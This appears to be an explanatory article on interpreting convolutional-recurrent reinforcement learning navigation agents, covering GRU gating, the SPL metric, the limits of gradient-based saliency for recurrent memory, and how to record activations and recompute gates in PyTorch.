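# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning navigation agents that combine convolutional and recurrent layers

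## What a convolutional-recurrent navigation agent is

A navigation agent is a program that steers a robot, or a simulated body in a virtual building, towards a goal. Many learn to do this from experience instead of following a route that a planner computes on a map. Their main input is the picture from a forward-facing camera, and they output one movement command at a time, such as "turn left" or "go forward".

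The agent uses two neural networks to turn the picture into a command. A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, whose constants (the weights) are set by training. A convolutional network, or CNN, turns the current picture into a list of numbers called features. A recurrent network, or RNN, then combines the features with the hidden state, a list of numbers it has kept from the previous step. In the basic design, the hidden state is the agent's only record of what the camera showed earlier. Because the weights are learned, the program contains no handwritten rules about doors or walls. Interpreting the agent means finding out after training what its numbers stand for and which of them affect where it goes.

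### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that lead to more reward over the following steps become more likely. The policy is the mapping from what the agent has observed to probabilities over its actions.

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, trained an agent of this kind so that they could display its memory. Its small size makes it a good example. The agent moves through a walled room in ViZDoom, a research simulator built on the video game Doom, where walls and four items take random positions at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task). It has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. It receives 0.5 for each correct item, and each step subtracts 0.0001. Touching an item out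 of order ends the episode with a reward of -0.25. An episode can last up to 525 steps, so the step penalty totals at most about 0.05, a tenth of the reward for one item.

The agent isn't rewarded directly for remembering anything, so if the trained agent stores where it passed the health pack, it does so only because storing it led to more reward. The rewards are also late and rare. Collecting an item may depend more on a turn made forty steps ago than on the last move, which makes it hard to determine which actions led to the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

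### Why one picture is not enough

The camera in the DRLViz task covers 90 degrees. The current picture doesn't show what is behind the agent or behind a wall, or what the agent has already done. If there is a health pack straight ahead, the agent should move forward if it has already collected both armours and steer away if it hasn't, but the picture can be the same in both cases.

The agent's environment is partially observable, meaning the current image does not contain everything the agent needs to act well. Formally, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent receives an observation $o$ that depends on $s$, but different states can produce the same observation. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives an example from the video game Pong. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, and a player needs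 to know the direction to place the paddle.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest measurement of how much a recurrent layer helps with navigation. One of its test mazes is I-shaped, with the goal hidden in an alcove at the end of one of four arms. The goal changes arm only between episodes. Each time the agent reaches the goal, the simulator moves the agent to a new starting point, and it has to find the goal again. An agent without a recurrent layer took 9.3 seconds on average to reach the goal the first time and 9.0 seconds on later visits, so having found the goal once barely helped. An agent with a recurrent layer took 15.3 seconds the first time and 3.2 seconds on later visits.

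That result does not hold in every maze. Where the goal never moved between episodes, the agent without memory performed competitively, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it had either stored the fixed layout in its weights or learned to follow walls. In a small maze with a randomly placed goal, the plain recurrent agent hardly improved either (from 11.1 seconds to 9.2), while a larger agent with extra inputs and training signals about halved its time, from 14.0 seconds to 7.1. A recurrent layer in the design is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent relies on memory, which has to be tested separately.

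### One step through the agent

At step $t$, the DRLViz agent receives a colour image $x_t$ that is 112 pixels wide and 64 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 21,504 numbers.

Three convolutional layers process the image first. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter a little and repeats until it has covered the whole image. The sums from each filter form a grid called a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large sums wherever brightness drops from left to right, as at the edge of a pillar. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter responds to the pattern wherever it appears.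 The next layer then applies its filters to these feature maps.

The grids shrink from layer to layer because filters usually move more than one pixel at a time. Mirowski and colleagues used 8 by 8 pixel filters that move four pixels at a time, followed by 4 by 4 filters that move two at a time. On a 112 by 64 image, those two layers would produce grids of 27 by 15 and then 12 by 6, and a third layer of 3 by 3 filters would produce grids of 10 by 4. The DRLViz agent's three layers also end with 10 by 4 grids, in 32 feature maps that hold 1,280 numbers in total.

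Each value in the maps corresponds to a region of the image. The agent then flattens the maps into one row of 1,280 values and passes them through a fully connected layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The result is the feature vector $f_t$, whose entries no longer correspond to particular regions of the image.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common kind of recurrent network, combines $f_t$ with the hidden state of the previous step and produces the new hidden state $h_t$, a vector of 128 numbers. Each of the 128 is a unit, and its value at a given step is its activation. A last fully connected layer turns $h_t$ into five scores, one for each action: forward, forward and right, right, left, forward and left. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. The whole step fits in three lines:

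$$f_t = \Phi(x_t)$$

$$h_t = \Psi(h_{t-1}, f_t)$$

$$\text{action probabilities} = \xi(h_t)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the convolutional layers and the fully connected layer after them, $\Psi$ for the GRU, and $\xi$ for the final layer with its softmax. Training sets the weights of all three together. During training, the agent sometimes takes a less probable action to explore; once trained, it always takes the most probable one. In these equations, the current picture $f_t$ affects the action only through the same 128 numbers that carry information about the past.

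### Inside the GRU

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the GRU as four equations. With the feature vector $f_t$ as input and $c_t$ for the candidate value, they are:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z f_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r f_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = \tanh(W f_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot c_t$$

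The vectors $z_t$, $r_t$, $c_t$ and $h_t$ each have 128 entries, one per unit. The weight matrices $W_z$, $W_r$ and $W$ act on the features, and the weight matrices $U_z$, $U_r$ and $U$ act on the previous hidden state. $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from -1 to 1. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and is often left out of the last equation. Many versions also add a constant, the bias, inside each bracket. At the start of an episode, $h_0$ is all zeros.

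The agent's memory comes from the last equation, where the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of each unit's old value is kept and how much of the new candidate value is mixed in. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, compares the gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. Suppose a unit's value is 0.8 and its candidate value is -0.5. With an update gate of 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (-0.5) = 0.67. With a gate of 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (-0.5) = -0.37. A gate that stays at 0.01 for a hundred steps leaves about 37 per cent of the original value in place, while a gate of 0.1 leaves about 35 per cent after ten. One hidden state can therefore contain both units that change slowly and units that change quickly, and a unit can switch from slow to fast when the picture changes, because the gate depends on $f_t$.

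The reset gate $r_t$ affects only the candidate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that when the gate's entries are near 1, the candidate is computed from the current input and the old state, as in a plain recurrent network. When they are near 0, it is computed from the current input alone, but the $1 - z_t$ term can still preserve the old value.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the other common kind, keeps a memory cell separate from the hidden state, and an output gate controls how much of that cell the rest of the network receives. It also has independent gates for erasing old content and adding new content, whereas the GRU controls both with the single gate $z_t$.

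PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, departs from the equations above in two ways. First, it applies the reset gate after multiplying the old state by the weight matrix, not before. Chung and colleagues tried both orders in preliminary experiments and found that they performed equally well. Second, PyTorch swaps $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so a gate near 1 means that the unit keeps its old value. The two forms are mathematically interchangeable because training can reverse the sign of the gate's weights, but a plot of a trained agent's update gate activity has opposite meanings under the two conventions.

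### PointNav, ObjectNav and SPL

Most work on indoor navigation uses two tasks, PointNav and ObjectNav, rather than collecting items in Doom. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written by a working group to make results comparable, defines the two tasks by their goals. In PointNav, the agent has to reach given coordinates, such as a point some metres ahead and to the right of where it started. In ObjectNav, it has to find an object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator, so it also needs to have learned what refrigerators look like and where people keep them.

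Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent end each episode itself with a "done" action. The agent succeeds if it stops close enough to the goal, by default within twice its own body width, and fails if it passes the goal without stopping.

Their main score is SPL, success weighted by path length. Each test episode gets a score of its own, and SPL is the average of those scores:

$$\text{episode score} = S \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

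$S$ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. Four made-up episodes show how it works:

| Episode | Success | Shortest path | Agent's path | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 10 m | 10 m | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 10 m | 20 m | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 6 m | 8 m | 0.75 |
| 4 | no | 5 m | 5 m | 0.00 |

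The success rate is 75 per cent, but the SPL is 2.25 / 4, or about 0.56. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good level of performance in complex buildings new to the agent.

SPL measures efficiency only by distance travelled. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that an agent can pause or turn on the spot without lowering its score, so two agents with equal SPL may behave quite differently. SPL is still in general use, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

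### Where the design came from and where it stands

Hausknecht and Stone started from the deep Q-network, an agent for Atari games that estimates the future reward of each action (its Q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate. That network had no memory, so it received the last four screens at once, which is enough to work out the direction of a ball. Hausknecht and Stone replaced its first fully connected layer with an LSTM and gave it one screen at a time. The new agent played well even in a version of Pong that blanked out each screen with a probability of one half. On nine ordinary Atari games it did about as well as the original on average, with a much higher score in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and a much lower one in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). They concluded that recurrence was a workable alternative to stacking screens but not a systematic improvement. However,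 those games need only a few screens of history, and an agent with only the last four screens can't recall an item that went out of view two hundred steps ago.

Mirowski and colleagues applied the combination to first-person mazes. Their better agents had two LSTMs, took their own speed and previous action as extra inputs, and learned to predict depth alongside the main task. The best of these matched an expert human player in the mazes with fixed goals and reached about 91 and 59 per cent of the human score in the two with moving goals. The DRLViz agent is based on this work. To shorten training, Jaunet and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a GRU and used a related training algorithm. By 2022 the design was common enough that Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues chose a CNN followed by a GRU as the standard base model for both PointNav and ObjectNav in *What do navigation agents learn about their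 environment?* (2022), though they noted that more specialised designs scored higher.

Researchers were still training recurrent policies in 2025. In *SEMNAV*, Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2025) built an ObjectNav agent with a 50-layer convolutional network and a two-layer GRU of 2,048 units per layer. Its main visual input is an image in which each pixel's colour marks the kind of object there. The agent learns by imitation, without rewards, as training makes its action probabilities match what people did in 77,000 recorded runs. The researchers used reinforcement learning only afterwards, to fine-tune the best variant, which raised its success rate from 76.2 to 77.75 per cent. The hidden state has the same form under both training methods, but the information it holds may well differ.

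Other recent systems navigate with vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text together. *ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four billion parameters that takes a written instruction and up to eight recent camera frames and produces a short path to follow. The frames give the model information about the past, whereas a GRU agent has only its hidden state. A second model writes and repairs programs for the robot, and can use the vision-language model as a tool as it does so. The full system succeeds in 80.8 per cent of ObjectNav episodes in HM3D, a collection of scanned real buildings, with an SPL of 0.38. The fine-tuned version of SEMNAV has an SPL of 0.40 in HM3D, but the two results may come from different releases of the scenes, so they don't show which system navigates better.

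## Why the recurrent state makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain

An agent that has only a convolutional network chooses each action from the current picture alone. A researcher who wants to know why it turned left can cover parts of the picture one at a time and note when the action changes. With a recurrent network, the action also depends on the hidden state from the previous step, and covering part of the current picture does not change that state.

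### The same picture can lead to different actions

Jaunet and colleagues asked three researchers who build such agents to look through recorded episodes of the item-collecting task. In one episode, the agent met the blue sphere, the last item on its list, before it had collected the red armour. An overlay that marks the pixels with the most effect on the action showed nothing at the sphere, and the hidden state didn't visibly change. The agent met the sphere again after collecting the other three items. This time the overlay marked the sphere, and the hidden state and the agent's behaviour both changed.

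The researcher concluded that the agent had deliberately ignored the sphere the first time. The evidence is weak because it comes from one episode and the two pictures were not identical, but this behaviour is what one would expect if the hidden state records which items the agent has collected. If so, a rule such as "the agent approaches the sphere when it sees it" is wrong for most of the episode, and studying the picture alone will not correct the rule.

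### The cause may be far back, or irrelevant to the task

An agent's decision can depend on an image it saw hundreds of steps earlier and no longer has. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes the fixed size of the hidden state as a bottleneck. Over a full DRLViz episode of 525 steps, the camera produces about 11.3 million numbers, while the hidden state holds 128. Someone who replays the old images can see what information the agent could have stored, but can't tell from them which parts it kept.

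The agent's behaviour doesn't show what it has stored either. One of the three researchers saw the agent repeat the action "right" for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end, and later saw it enter the same dead end and turn round again. He concluded that the agent had not stored the dead end. He may be right, but an agent that had stored it and never learned to use the information would behave the same way.

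Old images can also influence the agent when they are irrelevant. For *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten simple video games, each with a version that shows everything the agent needs and a version that hides part of it. In the fully visible version, past images should add nothing to the agent's estimate of future reward. The researchers trained agents with seven kinds of memory and measured how strongly each past image affected that estimate. With all seven, the influence was spread across the whole episode. They also report that unfamiliar situations can contaminate the memory and disturb the policy long afterwards. A robot may therefore take a wrong turn because of an earlier, unfamiliar image that had nothing to do with its route.

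Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, trained policies on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the current sensor reading gives it nearly all the information it needs. The policies still got worse when the researchers rebuilt the hidden state from the current reading alone. They suspect that the policies had learned to use the previous reading as well because it was always available.

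### A unit has no place in the picture

Flattening and the fully connected layer remove the image layout before the features reach the GRU, and each unit of the hidden state can depend on every feature. A single hidden unit therefore doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

A recurrent unit's number is also arbitrary. If we swap units 37 and 90, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the agent acts exactly as before. Two training runs that start from different random weights can store the same fact in different units, so a finding about unit 37 in one agent is not evidence about unit 37 in another.

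In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with agents that pass their features to an LSTM. They could blur one patch of the current frame and measure how the policy changed, but the memory vector has no image patches to blur, so they shrank the whole vector by 1 per cent and measured the effect. The resulting number at each step measures how much the memory mattered but doesn't show what it contained. In Pong and Breakout, this number peaked just before the ball reached the paddle. Greydanus and colleagues call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

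One fact can be spread across several units, because training doesn't confine it to one and the final layer combines all 128. One of the DRLViz researchers found two units that seemed to record the health pack in much the same way. Setting one of them to zero may leave the agent's route unchanged because the other still has enough effect on the action scores. Two units can also change a lot without changing the action scores, if the final layer uses only the difference between them. For example, their values might be 0.7 and 0.2 at one step and -0.3 and -0.8 at another, but the difference is 0.5 both times.

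### The agent's actions determine its later images

An image classifier receives its pictures from a dataset. A navigation agent's next picture depends on what it just did. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write the agent and its environment as two linked equations. One is the update of the hidden state. The other gives the next state of the environment, $e_{t+1}$, from the current state $e_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$:

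$$e_{t+1} = T(e_t, a_t)$$

The function $T$ stands for the simulator or the physical world. The new environment state gives the next image, and the loop starts again.

Many things change together during an episode. Once the agent has the green armour, it looks for the red one, so it is somewhere else, faces other walls and has less time left. A unit whose activation is high from step 200 onwards might encode the armour, the elapsed time, the far side of the room, or a recent series of left turns. Because the DRLViz simulator places the items at random, recording many episodes weakens the link between armour and place. Armour and time remain linked, because the agent must collect the items in a fixed order and so has more of them late in an episode.

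Because the reward arrives late, it doesn't show which individual decisions were good or bad. A researcher who wants to compare the hidden state during good and bad decisions needs another way to classify the decisions.

### Tracing an old image to the current action

It is possible to calculate how much an old image affects the current action scores, at least for small changes to the image. Let $u_t$ be the five action scores before the softmax, and let $x_s$ be an image from an earlier step $s$. Along a recorded run, $x_s$ can reach $u_t$ by only one route: through the features $f_s$, into the hidden state $h_s$, and then through every hidden state up to $h_t$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole route is the product of the derivatives of its parts:

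$$\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial x_s} = \frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{s+1}}{\partial h_s} \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial f_s} \cdot \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_s}$$

Each factor is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. An entry gives the change in that output per unit of a very small change in that input. Read from right to left, the factors follow the order of events:

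- $\partial f_s / \partial x_s$ is the effect of each old pixel on the features. It involves only the convolutional network and the fully connected layer, as they responded at step $s$.
- $\partial h_s / \partial f_s$ is the effect of the features on the hidden state through the GRU's input. For a unit whose update gate was almost closed at step $s$, it is usually small.
- The factors from $\partial h_{s+1} / \partial h_s$ to $\partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ carry the effect forward one step at a time. Each is a 128 by 128 matrix, and an image from 20 steps ago needs 20 of them.
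- $\partial u_t / \partial h_t$ is the effect of each unit on the action scores, which is just the weight matrix of the final layer.

The result has five rows and 21,504 columns, one for each number in the old image. Only the step-to-step factors become more numerous as the image gets older. For the GRU, each of them has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} = D(1 - z_i) + D(c_i - h_{i-1}) \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} + D(z_i) \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

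$D(v)$ is a matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part is the share of the old value that the unit keeps. The second arises because the old state helps set the gate, and the third because it helps set the candidate.

The product of many such matrices, like the product of many numbers, can shrink towards zero or grow without limit (*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2012). *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) shows that if every factor has a size of about $\lambda$, the product over $n$ steps is at most about $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, this bound is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.00003 after 100. With $\lambda = 1.1$, it is 6.7 and almost 14,000. In a GRU, the factors differ from step to step and from unit to unit, so one unit may preserve the effect of an old image while another loses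 it.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that shrinking is more common in trained agents. When they ran pairs of nearly identical copies, the small difference between them tended to shrink in trained policies and to grow in networks with random weights, although in two of their video games the trained policies took much longer to recover from a disturbance. They measured the agent and its environment together, so their results don't directly measure the product above.

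Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the same kind of derivatives to estimate how far back a policy looks. They average the number of steps back to each earlier observation, weighting each by the size of its derivative. In a test task where the agent has to repeat what it observed $k$ steps ago, the average should equal $k$, and the measured values rise with $k$.

### An example with one unit

Take a single unit that starts at 0, and hold its gates fixed. The agent sees a health pack, the update gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 1, so the unit's value becomes 0.9. Then 20 steps pass with nothing of interest in view, a gate of 0.01 and a candidate of 0. Each step keeps 99 per cent of the value:

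$$h_t = 0.9 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.74$$

With fixed gates, the unit's value is a weighted average of its starting value and all the candidates since. The weights are also its sensitivities to each of them:

| Source | Weight in the current value |
|---|---|
| Value before the health pack appeared | 0.08 |
| Candidate from the image with the health pack | 0.74 |
| Candidates from the 19 images in between, together | 0.17 |
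| Candidate from the current image | 0.01 |

The unit is 74 times as sensitive to the old candidate as to the current one. If this unit makes the agent turn left, a saliency map of the current image will leave out most of the cause. The map may still highlight something, such as the edge of a door, because some pixel always has more effect than the others.

### What the example and the derivatives leave out

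In a real GRU, the gates depend on both the current image and the previous state. In the example, the unit's sensitivity to the sum inside the gate's $\sigma$ is about 0.007, so a small change to the current image has very little effect through the gate. But if the image had shown the agent picking up the health pack, and the gate had opened to 0.9, the unit would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.07 in one step. The current image therefore matters a great deal because it contained nothing that would erase the memory, but a derivative barely reflects this.

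Fixing the gates also leaves out the other 127 units. They contribute to each candidate and can restore a fading value or overwrite it.

The derivative also understates the old image's importance because the candidate comes out of a $\tanh$, which flattens as it approaches 1. The more strongly the unit registered the health pack, the smaller the derivative becomes. The slope is 1 at a candidate of 0 but about 0.02 at 0.99. Measured at the sum inside the $\tanh$, the sensitivity is 0.74 × 0.02, or about 0.015, for the old image and 0.01 for the current one. The two images now look almost equally important, although the unit would be at 0 if the health pack had never appeared.

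In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) show that derivatives can miss the inputs an LSTM uses. They trained LSTMs to sort 100-step sequences into two classes. Each sequence was random noise except for a block of informative values. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, so it must have used those steps. Yet the overlap between its derivative map and the informative values was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. An LSTM modified to give old inputs a direct path to the output scored 0.124. With the block in the first 30 steps, the ordinary LSTM also had an overlap of 0.000, but it was right only 53.4 per cent of the time. It had hardly learned that task, so this second result is weaker evidence that derivatives miss inputs the LSTM uses.

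Their test on brain scans is closer to practical use. An LSTM had to identify which task a person was performing from scans of the task followed by scans of a rest period. Models trained on the rest scans alone did no better than chance. Even so, more than 70 per cent of the inputs that the derivatives ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period, apparently because it came last. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) found the same bias towards late steps in an ordinary LSTM and removed it with a special training procedure. The procedure is of limited use for explaining an existing agent, because retraining produces a different one.

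The chain rule also accounts only for effects inside the network. It holds the images between $s$ and $t$ fixed, even though a different image at $s$ might have made the agent turn the other way and see none of them.

### Comparison with agents without memory and with text models

An agent with only a convolutional network uses only the current image to choose an action, so the derivatives of its output with respect to earlier images are zero. The current image may still be hard to interpret, but a researcher does not need to examine earlier ones. The behaviour of an agent that receives the last four frames at once is only slightly harder to explain, since a researcher can examine all four. With a recurrent network, the agent's behaviour may depend on images from as far back as the start of the episode.

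Recurrent networks that process text have the same kind of hidden state and the same chain of derivatives, but they are easier to study. Jaunet and colleagues describe earlier work that printed the input text and coloured each character by the activation of one unit. If the unit becomes active inside quotation marks, the reader can see it. When a unit in a navigation agent becomes active, the camera image might contain a health pack, two walls and a pillar, and the researcher first has to find out which of them the convolutional network detected.

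*DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee et al., 2020) points to another difference between text models and agents: a text model's input doesn't depend on its output, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees. A researcher can change one word of a text and keep the rest the same. After changing one image, the researcher can either let the agent continue, which may change every later image, or feed it the recorded images, which its new actions might never have led it to see. The difference is smaller for a model that writes text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but that input is still made of readable words.

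A study by He and colleagues examined an agent that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre, using an overhead camera, convolutional layers and an LSTM. The convolutional layers could pick out the ball in both simulated and real images. The LSTM was harder to transfer to the real maze because it was sensitive to differences in how the ball moved, which depends on factors such as friction. The agent can detect friction only from the ball's movement over several frames, so whatever it has learned about a particular maze's friction is in the LSTM's state and can't be marked on an image.

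## Recording an agent's internal activations

To find out what an agent has stored, a researcher first needs a rollout, a recorded run in which a script saves the network's activations at every step, along with information about the simulated room. The researchers whom Jaunet and colleagues consulted while designing DRLViz used simpler methods. They watched videos of episodes, printed activations to the screen, sometimes only when an item was in view, and looked for unusual values by eye. For a network with 128 units and an episode of 525 steps, reading every activation would mean reading 67,200 numbers.

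### What to save at each step

For DRLViz, Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes with different item positions and starting points. At each step they saved the camera image, the action probabilities and the hidden state. They also saved simulator data on the agent's position, orientation and health, and the items in view. The file format published with the tool also has fields for the action taken, the running score and, for each visible object, its name, its place in the room and its horizontal position in the image. The simulator data serve as labels and are never given to the agent as input. A researcher can use them to check whether a unit's activation changes with, for example, the presence of a health pack on the left.

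Four more items are worth saving, although that format doesn't include them:

- The feature maps of the last convolutional layer show what the network detected and where, before flattening removes the layout.
- The feature vector $f_t$ is the GRU's input, and anyone who wants to recompute the gates needs it.
- The gates show when a unit kept its old value and when it took a new one.
- The value estimate is a second output of agents trained with actor-critic methods, as the DRLViz agent was. It predicts the reward still to come, so a sudden drop can point to a step worth examining.

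The table gives the storage for one full episode of the DRLViz agent, at one byte for each number in an image and four bytes for every other number. The length of the feature vector and the number of simulator facts are assumptions.

| Item | Numbers per step | 525 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image, uncompressed | 21,504 | 11.3 MB |
| Last convolutional feature maps | 1,280 | 2.7 MB |
| Feature vector | 256 | 0.54 MB |
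| Hidden state before the update | 128 | 0.27 MB |
| Hidden state after the update | 128 | 0.27 MB |
| Both gates and the candidate | 384 | 0.81 MB |
| Action probabilities and value estimate | 6 | 0.01 MB |
| Simulator facts | 20 | 0.04 MB |

The total is about 16 MB, most of it images. The state before the update is the previous row's state, except where a new episode starts, but saving it separately takes little space and lets you check each row by itself. Earlier convolutional layers take more space. If the first layer also had 32 feature maps, each 27 by 15, saving it would add 27 MB.

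Jaunet and colleagues report an average of about 30 MB per episode, though they record fewer items. They store everything as text in a JSON file, which makes each encoded image a third larger, and they include a saliency image for every step. File size doesn't matter for 20 episodes, but for 10,000 full episodes the hidden states alone would take 2.7 GB in binary form and the uncompressed images 113 GB. Lossless compression makes the images smaller. Lossy compression such as JPEG is riskier because it alters the pixels, so running the saved images through the network again would give slightly different features.

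### Capturing layer outputs with forward hooks

PyTorch represents each layer as a module. A researcher can attach a forward hook to a module, which is a function that PyTorch runs each time the module has computed its output. The copy of PyTorch's documentation hosted by Deepchecks gives the hook three arguments: the module, its inputs and its output. For an agent whose last convolutional layer and fully connected layer have the names `conv3` and `fc`, the code can be this short:

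```python
log = {}

def save(name):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        log[name] = output.detach().cpu().clone()
    return hook

agent.conv3.register_forward_hook(save("feature_maps"))
agent.fc.register_forward_hook(save("features"))
```

After each step, the script copies the contents of `log` into the episode's record. The agent's own code doesn't change. PyTorch can also attach one hook to every module at once with `torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook`, but its developers intend that function only for debugging and profiling.

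A recording hook should return nothing, because PyTorch replaces the layer's output with any value the hook returns. By default, hooks don't receive arguments passed by name, so if the agent's code passes its hidden state as `hx=h`, the hook receives it only if the researcher sets `with_kwargs=True`. The code calls `clone()` because some networks apply the next operation in place, overwriting the layer's output to save memory. Without a copy, the log would contain the overwritten values.

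### Recovering the gates of a GRU or LSTM

A hook on a GRU module can record hidden states but not gates. According to PyTorch's *GRU* documentation, the module returns the hidden state of its last layer at every step and the hidden state of each layer at the final step. In PyTorch's source code, the whole GRU is a single call to compiled code (a fused layer), so it contains no smaller modules to attach a hook to. GRUCell, the single-step version, also returns only the new hidden state.

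The gates depend only on the weights, the feature vector and the previous hidden state, so a researcher can recompute them. The formulas for $r_t$ and $z_t$ are the ones given earlier, with PyTorch's biases added inside each bracket. For the candidate and the new state, the script has to follow PyTorch's variant, where $b$ and $b'$ are the candidate's two biases:

$$c_t = \tanh(W f_t + b + r_t \odot (U h_{t-1} + b'))$$

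$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot c_t$$

PyTorch stacks the three input matrices into one, in the order reset gate, update gate, candidate. With 128 units, each takes up 128 of the 384 rows. PyTorch stacks the hidden-state matrices in the same order. The bias $b'$ belongs inside the bracket that the reset gate multiplies, which is easy to miss when copying the equations from a paper. If the $h_t$ recomputed with the last equation matches the one the layer returned, the gates are almost certainly right.

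An LSTM's memory cell is separate from its hidden state, and PyTorch's *LSTM* layer returns the hidden state for every step but the cell only for the last one. The hidden state can't replace the cell in the log, because each of its entries is the output gate times the $\tanh$ of the cell value. A cell value of 2 with an output gate of 0.05 appears in the hidden state as about 0.05, so a plot of the hidden state would suggest that the unit is idle even though the cell still holds the information. Calling the LSTM one step at a time returns the cell after every step. In a stacked network like SEMNAV's two-layer GRU, this approach also returns the lower layer's state at every step.

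NeuralHydrology's *CustomLSTM* tutorial shows the full procedure on a different problem, predicting river flow from 365 days of weather. The researcher trains the fast fused LSTM, copies its weights into a slower LSTM written out step by step, and runs both on the same data. The predictions agree to within 0.00001, and the slower version also returns the cell state, hidden state, three gates and candidate for every day. One of the 20 cell values closely followed the temperature. This is unsurprising, since temperature was one of the inputs, but seeing it required the slower version because the fused layer returns only the last day's cell values for each sample. diagnnose, a library for recurrent language models, includes a rewritten LSTM for the same purpose.

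### Recording errors that produce no warning

A script with a recording error usually runs to the end and gives plausible numbers. Memory resets are a common source of these errors. If the script doesn't set the hidden state (and an LSTM's cell state) back to zeros between episodes, the DRLViz agent could begin a new episode with the memory of having collected all four items. A script can also reset the state at every step by mistake. PyTorch fills in zeros whenever the script doesn't pass a hidden state, so an agent whose script never passes one still produces actions but has no memory of earlier steps.

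Timing errors are harder to spot. Training code often stores each image $x_t$ with the input state $h_{t-1}$ rather than the output state $h_t$, because repeating the calculation requires both inputs. If a researcher reuses those records, the memory will appear to respond to everything one step late. A script that reads the agent's position after carrying out the action can cause the opposite error, because that position belongs to the next image. The DRLViz agent trained with a frame skip of four, which normally means one decision for every four game frames, so a simulator log kept per frame would have four entries for each hidden state.

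Such shifts can change an interpretation. The two DRLViz units that seemed to record the health pack became active four steps before the agent collected it. They may have been responding to the approach rather than the pickup, but the researcher has to rule out a misaligned log before arguing for this.

Running environments in parallel can cause further recording errors. Jaunet and colleagues trained with 16 parallel copies of the agent and updated the weights every 128 steps. By default, a PyTorch GRU takes arrays with steps along the first dimension and environments along the second. If a script passes 16 environments by 128 steps, the GRU processes the array as 16 steps in 128 environments and mixes the memories of unrelated runs. PyTorch raises no error if the script doesn't pass a starting state. The `batch_first` setting changes the order for inputs and outputs but not for the hidden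 state. Episodes in different environments also end at different times, so when one ends, the script has to reset only that environment's row of the hidden state. Recording one environment at a time is slower but avoids these problems.

The recording also depends on how the agent chooses actions. A run with sampled actions, as in training, soon departs from one in which the agent always takes the most probable action. If that action has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the two runs choose the same actions for 20 steps only 12 per cent of the time. A success rate from one kind of run therefore can't be matched to memory recordings from the other. The log should contain both the action probabilities and the action taken. The network also has to be in evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero, adds noise to the recording.

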